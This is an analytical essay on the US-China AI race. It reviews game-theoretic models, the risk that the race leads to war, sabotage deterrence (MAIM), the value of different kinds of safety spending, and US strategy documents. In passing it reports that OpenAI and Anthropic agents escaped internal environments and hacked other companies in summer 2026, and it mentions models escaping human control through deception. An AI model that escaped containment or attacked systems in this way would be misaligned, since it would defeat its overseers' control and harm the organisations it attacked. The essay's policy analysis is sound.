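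The threat works only if each side notices a breach, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies whose new systems stay hidden for a fixed time before deployment. A company can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers in the table, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing survives if systems stay hidden for up to 0.61 units of time. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is 0.09. Pacing fails however short the delay if the hazard is below 0.5, and survives any delay if the hazard is above 1.

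Amodei also proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside the companies, which would shorten the delay. Between states, the delay would be the time inspectors or intelligence agencies took to notice a secret programme. Secrecy may also be more dangerous than it is in the model, where hidden systems cause no harm before deployment. But the OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked other companies in the summer of 2026 had escaped from internal environments.

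Openness about capabilities can also increase risk when two states have similar capabilities. In the main example by Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge of capabilities becomes riskier than private knowledge at about the point where a state tied with its rival could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 65% by giving up ten points of safety.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both secrecy and openness speeding up a race. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, with hundreds already built, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviets had 4. Openness might have prevented that race. But the Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in 1957 revealed how close the two countries were in space technology and pushed the United States to speed up. Emery-Xu and colleagues'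 model is one-shot, so it doesn't include the benefit of openness in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where seeing what a rival does makes it possible to punish a breach.

### When catching up or safer technology changes the danger

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that choose in each period whether to deploy a technology or wait. Waiting gives them time to learn about the technology, at an uncertain pace. A state that knows more can deploy an equally powerful version more safely, and at the highest level of knowledge there is no danger. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1 and losing lowers it by e, so e is the same as L/D.

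A very hostile laggard that is close behind gambles on deploying early, so the risk falls if it catches up and can get the same performance more safely. A weaker or less hostile laggard stays out until it catches up, so catching up raises the risk. The leader may also deploy early to end the race before a reckless laggard causes a disaster, which is much like Tan's saviour premium.

Stafford and colleagues warn against reading these results as a reason for other countries to help one side catch up or get further ahead. They suggest that reducing hostility may work better, because in their model more hostility never lowers the risk.

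Safety research can also backfire by encouraging states to deploy a technology they would otherwise not use. In one of the paper's examples, L/D is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version available carries a 22% risk of disaster each time a state deploys it, there is an equilibrium in which neither state uses it, and the overall chance of disaster is about 4%. If research cuts the 22% to 16%, both states deploy the most powerful version at once, and the overall chance rises to about 17%. Further improvements lower it again.

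δ, the amount by which a measure lowers the home state's risk, can therefore be negative once the state responds to safer technology by deploying earlier. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until the improvement is large. There is less reason to wait when hostility is high, because states are more likely to be using the most dangerous version of the technology already.

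### Whether one side's restraint lowers the total risk

These models disagree mainly about what happens to the total risk when one side holds back and the other carries on.

| Model | Does one side's restraint lower the total risk? | What a government does on its own |
|---|---|---|
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | No, because the rival deploys at the same risk | Does not wait |
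| Abraham and colleagues | No, because one accelerating side brings the full risk | Holds back only if it expects the rival to |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, if the leader is the one that slows down | Slows down alone if it leads and the hazard is high |
| *Safety Not Guaranteed* | Yes, unless the rival deploys first | May wait, but may also deploy sooner if the technology becomes safer |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Yes, if the careful side wins | Takes more care when small leads matter less |

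Tan's model differs from Abraham and colleagues' because Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, while they also consider a rival that holds back. Once the rival accelerates, the same cancellation happens in their model. Tan instead explains the difference by saying that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his describes a race already under way.

A small change to Tan's example makes K matter to the decision again. Suppose that if the home state waits, the rival might wait too, until the risk has fallen from 20% to 5% and each side is equally likely to win. Waiting is then better than deploying if the rival is more than 39% likely to wait. If K doubles, that threshold falls to 22%, so a worse catastrophe now makes the state more willing to wait.

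Even if the rival would never wait, a government in Tan's race has good reason to spend on safety. The cancellation applies to the choice between going first and going second, but a government can also make its own system safer. Suppose a state is certain to be first and a measure would cut its risk from 20% to 19%. With the original numbers, the measure is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of being first by less than 12.5 percentage points. If K doubles, that limit rises to about 21 points. The state still won't delay so long that an equally risky rival goes first instead.

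In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the United States, as the leader, could lower the risk by slowing down on its own, while China would change nothing by slowing down unless it was about to take the lead. Either government could still help by funding research that raised the safety threshold faster, since both sides benefit from a higher threshold. The model treats the threshold's rate of increase as fixed, but its results suggest that publishing such research would make mutual pacing easier.

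### Does Tan's assumption fit AI?

Tan's assumption holds only if the rival is ready to deploy almost immediately. With an American lead of six to nine months, China could not take over at once if the United States held back. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and halves with every year of safety research. A leader that used all of a 7.5-month lead for safety research before deploying would cut the risk to 13%. In Tan's example, the leader's expected payoff would improve from −110 to about −40, and the improvement would be larger if the catastrophe were worse. Tan accepts that a leader can wait if it knows how far behind its rival is. In practice nobody knows that exactly, so the leader would have to stop waiting earlier or accept some chance of losing.

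The rival's progress also has to be independent of the leader's. Chinese developers copy American models and methods, so an American slowdown would probably slow them too. That would give both countries more time for safety work before either reached a given level of capability.

Tan also treats deployment as a single event that decides everything. But AI companies release new systems every few months and use stronger ones internally, so the danger is spread over time, as it is in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Slowing down is therefore useful even if it reduces the danger only for a while.

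Fudenberg and Koh's model understates the risk from a rival with weaker safeguards. It uses the same safety threshold for both sides and assumes that only the more capable side creates any danger. If Chinese systems became dangerous at a lower level of capability, letting China catch up would be riskier than the model implies. A weaker system could also cause a catastrophe while the leader was being careful.

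Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a version of their model in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Each state then takes fewer precautions, even though they can still lower the total risk, because its own care has less effect on whether its victory is safe. In the earlier race, where neither state knows anyone's capability, small leads are decisive and L/D is 0.3, the risk of catastrophe rises from 17% to 29% if the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's.

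Tan's assumption therefore fits a state that is behind, or a leader whose rival is about to catch up, much better than it fits a leader that is months ahead. The United States is still in the better position, but unless China also slows down, every month of American restraint uses up some of the lead that makes restraint effective.

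## The risk that the race itself leads to war

Most race models leave out the possibility that a rival attacks when it is falling behind. Sabotage or a strike on data centres might stop the leader from winning, but it could also start a war between two nuclear powers. Such a war would be a third loss to add to the two already in the calculation.

### Why a lead can provoke an attack

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. It can happen even if both sides would prefer peace and neither is mistaken about the facts. The rising state can promise not to abuse its future power, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it has the power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply this argument to an American lead in AI. They stress that the lead doesn't have to be decisive. If the Chinese government merely thinks it might be,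 and fears for its own survival, it could accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent that lead.

The belief that a lead in AI brings permanent dominance makes a government count a rival's lead as a large loss, and it also makes racing more dangerous. A state that is behind and holds this belief has a reason to risk war before the leader finishes, which it wouldn't have if it thought a lead was worth little. If American officials say that losing the race would be as bad as extinction, Chinese officials might see an American victory the same way.

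The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, according to *Superintelligence Strategy*. It decided not to, even though China did not yet have a bomb to retaliate with. An attack on American AI projects today would be far riskier for China, because the United States has nuclear weapons.

### The Manhattan trap

In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap*, which Katzke and Futerman published that December, takes two assumptions from people who want such a race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, well informed and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should not want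 to race.

Their first reason is war. They see only three ways for an American project to avoid a serious risk of attack:

- China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against.
- The project might stay secret, but its data centres, energy use and supply chains would be hard to hide.
- China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety.

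The last case complicates the argument that the United States can use its lead to slow down, because a long lead also gives China the strongest reason to attack. Better security preserves the value of the lead by making it harder for Chinese spies to steal the results, but it also gives China more reason to use force.

The other two dangers are loss of control and the erosion of liberal democracy. Superintelligence would be militarily decisive only if it improved too fast for rivals to catch up, and improvement that fast would also leave very little time to work out how to control it. A small group whose AI could defeat any foreign army could also overthrow its own government.

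These dangers are why Katzke and Futerman call the race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. But they also give an example in which a state would race. The United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction (L equals D), so it builds. If the Chinese system also has a 10% risk of catastrophe, the United States should hold back whenever L/D is below about 0.44. Even if L equals D, it should hold back if building adds an expected loss from war of more than 10% of D. Racing therefore makes sense only if L is high and the risk of war is low, which is unlikely when the rival thinks losing the race would be equally bad.

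The argument works only against people who accept both assumptions. A government that expects a rival's lead to be harmful but not decisive can want to stay ahead without expecting anyone to start a war over it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack could keep the peace. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after Cold War mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state trying to build superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it keeps control of the system, so the rivals will disable the project before it is finished. Every state knows this, which should deter each of them from trying.

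A state would first use spies to find targets. Bribed insiders or hackers could then corrupt the training data or the model itself. If that failed, the state could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that data centres depend on, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that MAIM already describes the situation between the superpowers, because sabotage is much easier than defence. Building a huge data centre underground could take three to five times as long as building a normal one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it.

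If MAIM worked, the leader would lose very little by taking safety measures. It could slow down without fearing that its rival would finish first, because it could stop the rival from finishing.

But a state can sabotage only what it can find. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says the stability of such a regime depends on whether each side can see enough of the other's work and disrupt it. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show whether it is running chatbots or training a superintelligence, and a better algorithm may leave nothing to see. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections.

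It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. AI is taking over AI research gradually, so there may be no obvious moment when a bid for superintelligence begins. A rival could go right up to a precise red line, while a vague one could lead to an attack that the rival didn't expect and saw as unprovoked.

Escalation is the most serious problem. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could stop them only with missile strikes, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable. MAIM therefore conflicts with good security, because defences that keep spies from stealing a model also block a rival's milder ways of stopping the project.

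*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists earlier campaigns of sabotage against the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. These campaigns are weak evidence that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would be stable. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built its arsenal anyway.

### How likely a war over AI is

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) names being overtaken, war and loss of control as the three risks. It also describes ways a race could cause an unplanned war. Governments can count missiles but not AI capabilities, so both sides might expect to win. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis. Taiwan, which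 makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a place where a war could start.

Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that a state would attack deliberately. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not stop the project, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over computing that looks harmless. They think clear signs of an intelligence explosion could change this, because the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. They see little public evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence now, and warn that American talk of a race could start one.

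The political scientist James Fearon raises stronger doubts in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of essays commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that AGI would not let anyone safely invade a nuclear power. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if a country with AGI could shoot down every missile, its enemies could smuggle nuclear bombs into its cities. Fearon therefore sees no case for either an all-out race or a preventive attack.

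If Fearon is right, L and the risk of war are both lower than many people think. But leaders act on what they believe, as Karl Mueller of RAND points out in another of the essays. They could still go to war over an advantage that AGI could never have given anyone, which would be the most wasteful outcome.

Mueller is still fairly optimistic. States often fear their rivals but rarely go to war with them, because deterrence usually works. China might also prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy them, in which case wrecking their laboratories would be counterproductive. Mueller worries more about small, deniable attacks. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI projects in return may not deter a state that is behind in the race, because it has less to lose. Mueller advises the leading state to reduce obvious vulnerabilities, get better at tracing attacks and avoid overselling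 what AGI can do. Avoiding overselling is difficult when AI companies attract investors by promising that AGI will transform the world.

In her essay, Sarah Kreps argues that a fast and fairly open race could be safer than a slow one, because the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when governments don't know what their rivals have. Miles Brundage answers that competition makes companies and governments cut corners. The Cold War became more stable only after years of diplomacy, whereas AI could change the balance of power within weeks. Brundage also fears a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides escalate before people can stop them. Kreps admits that a state which is open while its rival keeps secrets may put itself at a disadvantage. That gives both sides a reason to hide their progress, so a race is more likely to be fast than open.

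The United States can also make an attack less likely by reassuring its rival. Patell and Guest note that a rival has a strong reason to attack only if it believes that AI can bring dominance, that the United States is about to achieve dominance, and that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. Weakening any of these beliefs may be enough. But promises are easy to make, and even gestures that require large sacrifices prove little, because a government that planned to dominate China would make those sacrifices to avoid being attacked first. It would be more convincing to attach a penalty to breaking the promise, for example by placing assets in escrow that the United States would forfeit. Even then, the penalty may be too small if dominance is worth enough.

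### Adding war to the formula

Let w be the chance that the race leads to a nuclear war, and N what home citizens lose in one. If the race resumes after the war with the same odds, then

expected loss = w·N + (1 − w·N/D) × {q·a·D + (1 − q)·[b·D + (1 − b)·L]}

The part in curly brackets is the old formula. It is multiplied by the factor in front because people who die in the war can't also be harmed by AI.

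In a hypothetical case, the United States is considering a crash programme that would raise its chance of being first from 80% to 85%. The risk of catastrophe is 10% whoever wins, and L/D is 0.3. If there is no war, the programme lowers the expected loss from 15.4% of D to about 14%. If a nuclear war would kill half of all Americans, raising the chance of one by 3.1 percentage points would cancel that gain.

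On the same numbers, China has an 85% chance of losing the race if it waits. Suppose a strike on American data centres would make the race even again but might start a nuclear war that killed half of each country's people. The table shows how much risk of such a war China would accept if it puts L/D at the same level as the United States does.

| L/D | Highest risk of nuclear war at which China gains by striking | Rise in the chance of nuclear war that cancels the American gain |
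|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% | 1.0 points |
| 0.3 | 25% | 3.1 points |
| 0.6 | 60% | 6.6 points |
| 1 | any | 11.8 points |

A higher L/D makes the programme more valuable to the United States, but it also makes China willing to take much greater risks to stop it. Suppose China strikes at the highest risk it would accept. It is then no better off than if it had waited with an 85% chance of losing. Americans are just as badly off, because the strike leaves the race level and a war would kill the same share of both populations. For them, the strike is as bad as a 70-point fall in their chance of winning, from 85% to 15%. The programme raised that chance by only five points, so it does more harm than good if it makes a strike more than about seven percentage points more likely.

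This limit is the same for any L/D up to about 0.8, so Americans who think a lead is more decisive have no stronger case for the programme if China agrees with them. If the strike carried no risk of nuclear war, the United States would lose only its lead, and the limit would be about 14 points.

The war term can also count in favour of safety measures that slow the leader. With L/D at 0.3, a measure that lowers the American chance of being first by two percentage points makes up for that loss if it also lowers the chance of nuclear war by about 1.3 points. A few more weeks of testing would hardly affect China's military planning, but giving up a crash programme might affect it if China could see that the United States had done so.

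## Which safety spending shrinks and which grows once a rival is counted

A government can lower its risk in many ways without slowing AI development. Some safety spending doesn't change either state's position in the race, and some lengthens the home state's lead. Other spending makes the rival's systems safer or limits the damage no matter who causes it. Fear of a rival's lead makes some of this spending less valuable and some more valuable, and doesn't affect the value of the rest.

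The table uses the worked example's 80% chance of being first and 10% risk of catastrophe whoever wins. Each row except the last gives the value of lowering a risk by one percentage point. The values are in trillions of dollars, and they are upper limits because they count every American life as worth $10 million.

| Spending | What it changes | Rival's lead ignored (L = 0) | L/D = 0.3 | L = D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
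| Alignment research | Home risk | 27.2 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| Pre-release testing | Home risk; chance of being first falls 2 points | 26.5 | 8.2 | −34.7 |
| Security of model weights | Home risk; chance of being first rises 2 points | 27.9 | 46.2 | 89.1 |
| Sharing safety methods | Rival's risk | 6.8 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Resilience, such as biodefence | Both risks | 34.0 | 32.0 | 27.2 |
| Verification technology | 10% chance that the rival adopts the testing rule too | 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.7 |

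Valuing a life at the $0.75 million that Chevalier derived from asteroid defence makes every figure about 13 times smaller but doesn't change their order. The table doesn't include the cost of a percentage point, which could differ enormously from row to row.

### Research that takes nothing from the race

Alignment research keeps its full $27 trillion because it doesn't change who wins. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers. But a company that moves people and compute from capability research to alignment research slows itself down.

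Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* considers another source of compute for safety research, the compute that serves customers. Using it leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. If development at full speed has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe, a lab that shifts a large share of customer compute to safety at the start cuts the chance to 14%, and if the chance is 75%, the same shift cuts it to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the chance by less than one additional percentage point.

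Even cutting the home risk by a full extra point, to 14%, would justify only a short delay. With the rival's risk still at 25% and L/D at 0.3, the cut is worthwhile if it lowers the home state's chance of being first by less than about 2.3 points, which is roughly three weeks of delay at today's lead. The weakness is that Gan's lab has a committed stock of compute. A real company that turned customers away would earn less and might buy fewer chips later, so some of the delay would return.

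Public grants to universities mostly avoid this problem. ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that the federal government should pay for AI assurance (checking that systems are safe and reliable) because companies and philanthropists don't pay for enough of it. ARI cites the National Institutes of Health as a precedent because its research spending led to more patents without crowding out private investment.

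Alignment research may even help in the race. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) treats misalignment as a military problem and cites past failures of unreliable software. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft. AI that does what its operators intend is more useful to an army, so research that made military AI dependable would be worth more than $27 trillion in this calculation.

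### What a day of testing costs

Delay accounts for more of the cost of testing an AI model before release than the tests themselves do. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, argued that testing is too cheap to slow innovation. A good set of tests before release would cost around $235,000, or 0.12% of the estimated $191 million that Google spent on training its Gemini model. But with a 7.5-month lead and L/D at 0.3, each day of American delay lowers the chance of being first by about 0.1 percentage points. At the ceiling prices, that is a loss of nearly $1 trillion, or about four million times the cost of Wilson's tests.

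Wilson's better argument is that tests before public release don't stop American security agencies from using a model early, through private agreements with the company, or stop the company from using it for research. If only sales have to wait, testing slows American AI progress by almost nothing and is worth nearly as much as alignment research.

Such tests would have come too late for the agents that escaped from OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, because those agents were running inside the companies. A rule that also covered internal use would address more of the danger but take more time.

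Testing could also recover some of the time it takes by preventing accidents. Jason Matheny of RAND told Congress in 2023 that a major AI accident in the United States could erase its lead, much as nuclear accidents set back the acceptance of nuclear power. If an accident stopped American developers for three months, their chance of being first would fall by about 11 percentage points, based on the bell curve used earlier for the size of the lead. To offset a two-point loss from slower development, testing would have to reduce the chance of such an accident by almost 20 percentage points, which is a lot to expect. If the accident stopped them for a year, a reduction of about four points would be enough.

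### Security of model weights and methods

Counting the rival's lead adds far more dollars to the value of security than to anything else in the table. In 2024 RAND studied how to protect model weights and warned that if AI advanced quickly, companies would have to start investing far more right away. RAND's five security levels are now the usual scale. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks, RAND has proposed 262 level-three controls against attackers such as organised criminals, and companies could put them in place in 6 to 12 months.

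Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to stop the most capable states. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) want SL5 standards for data centres that also preserve productivity. Nevo adds in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will increasingly help weaker attackers too, so China isn't the only reason to pay for this level of security.

Ideas are harder to protect than weights. A company can lock down the servers that hold weights, but researchers carry ideas in their heads and can leak them in a conversation or on a visible screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to steal them. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each person learns only what their work requires. The lower levels of protection are close to what RAND considers good industry practice, and many leading developers may already meet them. The higher levels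 require isolated systems and buildings. Researchers who can't discuss each other's results will probably make slower progress, so a state could lose more of its lead by guarding ideas than it would have lost to theft.

Whether security adds two points to the chance of being first therefore depends on how likely theft is. In the earlier case, strict security causes a month's delay, and the theft it prevents would erase a 7.5-month lead. Security then raises the chance of being first by about 2.7 points if the chance of that theft is one in five, but lowers it by 0.3 points if the chance is one in ten.

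The other assumption, that the home risk falls by one point, looks reasonable. In an earlier example, stolen copies of the winning model added 1.4 points to the total risk, and preventing a bit more than half of those thefts would lower the home risk by one point.

### Paying to make the rival safer

Sharing safety methods lowers b, the risk if the rival wins. The saving is

(1 − q) × Δb × (D − L)

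where Δb is the fall in the rival's risk. The last factor is D − L because home citizens who escape the rival's catastrophe still have to live behind the rival. With Δb at one point and L/D at 0.3, this is 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.7 × D, or $4.8 trillion. If L equals D it is zero. If the race is even, the same help is worth $11.9 trillion.

Governments already share some safety tools that rivals can use. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, its software for testing models, and anyone can use it, including Chinese developers. Evaluation tools are good to share because they do little to make models more capable. Many other safety methods improve capabilities too. Training on human feedback, for example, came partly out of safety research and also made chatbots much more useful. Sharing a method that cuts China's risk by one point stops being worthwhile for the United States if it also lowers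 the American chance of being first by about half a point, which is equivalent to roughly five days of lead.

Verification technology lets each side check that the other is keeping an agreement. Chips that report their location are one component, and the AI company employees who appealed to the US government in July 2026 wanted the government to support more such tools. The technology is valuable because it lets both countries take a measure that one would otherwise take alone, though it doesn't prevent a catastrophe by itself.

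If China adopted the testing rule as well, the delays would cancel and China's own risk would fall by a percentage point, so the rule would be worth $32 trillion to Americans instead of $8 trillion. A 10% chance of that $24 trillion gain is worth $2.4 trillion. If nobody minded a Chinese lead, the same chance would be worth only about $0.7 trillion, because the United States could test alone at almost no loss. Being able to check that a rival is keeping an agreement is therefore worth more to the governments that fear their rivals most, even though they trust agreements least.

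### Resilience and riding out the race

Resilience helps a country no matter which country causes the disaster. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) gives a reason to expect the disaster's country of origin to matter less over time. Once a frontier developer has demonstrated a capability, better hardware and algorithms make it cheaper to copy, so more groups find it worth acquiring. Export controls delay this, but in the long run governments have to control whatever is needed to turn a model into harm.

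For a virus designed with AI, that means detecting it early and having protection ready. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on RAND exercises about such a crisis and suggests improving biological surveillance and early warning, and monitoring who has dangerous AI. The wastewater monitoring and protective equipment on Shulman and Thornley's list serve the same purpose.

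A state that expects to lose the race should care about resilience even more. If its chance of being first is 20%, a one-point cut in both risks is worth almost four times as much to it as a one-point cut in the home risk alone. But biodefence protects only against catastrophes that spread through disease. A stockpile of masks is not much use against AI systems that have escaped control and can look for other weapons.

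Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply the idea of resilience to the race. They think an all-out race, driven by the belief that the first state to reach AGI gains an overwhelming and lasting advantage, endangers the United States. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow AI down. They model the strategy on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War.

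The strategy of riding out a rival's lead lowers L in the formula. If it cut L/D from 0.3 to 0.2, the direct saving would be about $61 trillion, more than any row of the table. Losing the race would also do less damage, so the country could be more cautious, and the value of the testing rule would rise from $8 trillion to $14 trillion. China would also gain less from a strike, since it could disrupt less. The counter-weapons are the doubtful part of the strategy, because defences that stop Chinese drones or missiles could also blunt Chinese retaliation, and Beijing might see them as preparation for an attack.

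Jackson (2026), also at RAND, goes further in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* and treats risk management as a way to win. Jackson distinguishes the sprint to advanced AI from the marathon of using it. Accidents and misuse during the marathon reduce the benefits of AI, so the country that best contains these harms may gain the most in the end. In Jackson's illustration, a runner-up with costs only 5% below the winner's eventually overtakes it.

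That result holds only if the costs are nearly as large as the benefits. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and costs of 97, and the winner starts two years early. The winner nets 3 a year. The runner-up, with costs 5% lower, nets almost 8 and catches up little more than a year after it starts. If the costs are 50, catching up takes forty years. Jackson describes the incidents so far as relatively modest in cost, which puts the world closer to the second case. The argument also assumes that the winner leaves the runner-up free to compete, so it lowers the loss from merely being behind but does little to lower the loss from being dominated.

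### Break-even tests and public budgets

Nobody can measure how much a research programme reduces the risk of catastrophe. A break-even analysis avoids this problem by calculating how large the reduction would have to be for the programme to repay its cost. Jackson and Frelinger used this approach in an October 2025 RAND report on preventing and preparing for AI disasters. *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, apparently also a RAND study, applies it to a large national research programme. According to a summary by Society Speaks (2026), the study examines whether the investment could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

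The same test can be applied to the New Lines Institute's (2026) proposal that the US government coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years on AI for safety-critical uses. At the ceiling prices, and with no speed cost, the programme would pay for itself if it lowered the home risk of catastrophe by about one in 1.8 million. At Chevalier's much lower price for a life, the reduction would have to be about one in 136,000. Counting the rival changes these thresholds only if the programme causes delay, in which case two minutes of delay would cost as much as the whole programme.

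Public bodies have had much less to spend. Congress allotted up to $10 million for 2024 to the US AI Safety Institute, which has since become CAISI. The British government put an initial £100 million into the 2023 taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. Britain isn't itself in contention to build AGI first, so it has less to fear from delay. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* found that about 6% of the US National Science Foundation's AI funding went to robustness and about 2% to interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

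Even a CAISI budget of $100 million, ten times its 2024 level, would pay for itself at the ceiling prices if it lowered the home risk by one in 27 million. Fear of China can't explain budgets this small, because most of what these bodies could buy with more money, such as research, security work and testing tools, would do little or nothing to slow AI development.

### When capabilities pass for security

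A government that accepts these arguments might still spend the money on something else. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security (2025)* argues that AI developers have taken over the language of safety and weakened the risk thresholds that apply to defence systems. Regulators worked out those thresholds for nuclear technology during the Cold War, but no comparable agreement exists for AI. On this view, appeals to a rival lower the standard for what counts as safe rather than move money from one kind of safety to another.

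The classification above is open to this kind of abuse because it gives its highest value to whatever an agency can call security. In the New Lines proposal, research that makes AI reliable enough for sensitive uses might prevent accidents, or it might mainly allow an army to use AI in more places. Rideout's counter-weapons have the same problem. Both the American and the British institutes dropped "safety" from their titles in 2025, though that alone doesn't show that their work changed. CAISI's tests of Chinese models help estimate q and b, but they don't make any American model safer.

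Capability spending has some value in a national calculation. With L/D at 0.3, raising the American chance of being first by two percentage points is worth about $18 trillion. But that gain disappears if the extra speed raises the home risk of catastrophe by 0.7 percentage points, and classifying the spending as safety hides this added risk.

Public money also buys little speed. Suppose American companies spend $500 billion a year on AI and the government adds $10 billion, or 2%. On Alexander's conversion from compute to time, that buys three to six days of lead, worth about $3–6 trillion. The same $10 billion spent on safety research that slows nobody would be worth more if it lowered the home risk by more than 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. That is much harder to achieve than the break-even thresholds, and the research might fall short. But $10 billion would multiply the budgets of public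 AI safety bodies many times over, while adding little to what companies already spend on capabilities.

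## How US strategy documents weigh competition with China against AI safety

None of the main American strategies on AI puts a value on either a catastrophe or a Chinese lead. Their authors often describe one of these losses, and sometimes both, but they never state how much of one risk they would accept to reduce the other. What they require, and what they ask Congress to fund, is better evidence of how they weigh the two. (A president can give agencies orders but only Congress can give them money, so executive orders rarely come with a budget.)

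### Safety as part of leadership, 2021–2024

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. Its members, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's AI leader within a decade. They worried most about American military superiority, and they wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. They could defend that sum without putting a precise value on a Chinese lead, because with L/D at 0.3 and a life valued at $10 million, a year's spending would pay for itself if it raised the American chance of being first by about one in 30,000.

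The same report has a chapter on how to justify confidence in AI systems, because soldiers and officials won't use AI they can't trust. The commission therefore considered reliability a condition of military leadership. It also wanted Washington to declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on roughly that in November 2024, so rivals can evidently agree on a safety rule when it slows neither of them.

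Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, was mostly about the dangers of AI itself, and China plays almost no part in it. The opening lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, harm to workers and risks to national security, most of which fall far short of a catastrophe, but the rules went further. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, how they protected its weights and how it did in safety tests. The order's definition of a dangerous model included models that could escape human control through deception.

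Alexander's estimates suggest that reporting of this kind delays a developer by a few days at most, so it hardly affects the race. The order also targeted rivals by directing the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines.

A year later, in October 2024, Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI whose title names both leadership and safety. He warned that a government slow to adopt AI would fall behind strategic competitors, and that losing the technological edge would weaken safety and human rights around the world. In the formula, the second warning amounts to a claim that *b* is higher than *a*, so winning the race lowers the risk of catastrophe as well as avoiding *L*.

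In the memorandum, Biden told the US AI Safety Institute to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, if their developers agreed. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on its own, or automate the development of other dangerous models. Biden also told the intelligence agencies to do more to protect American developers from foreign spies. Both measures score well in a national calculation even when L is high.

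### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Less than four weeks after the memorandum, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. This was the first recommendation in its annual report. The commission wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and wanted the Pentagon to give the AI industry the highest priority rating for supplies. Aschenbrenner had made much the same case for a sprint to superintelligence that summer, as The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) points out.

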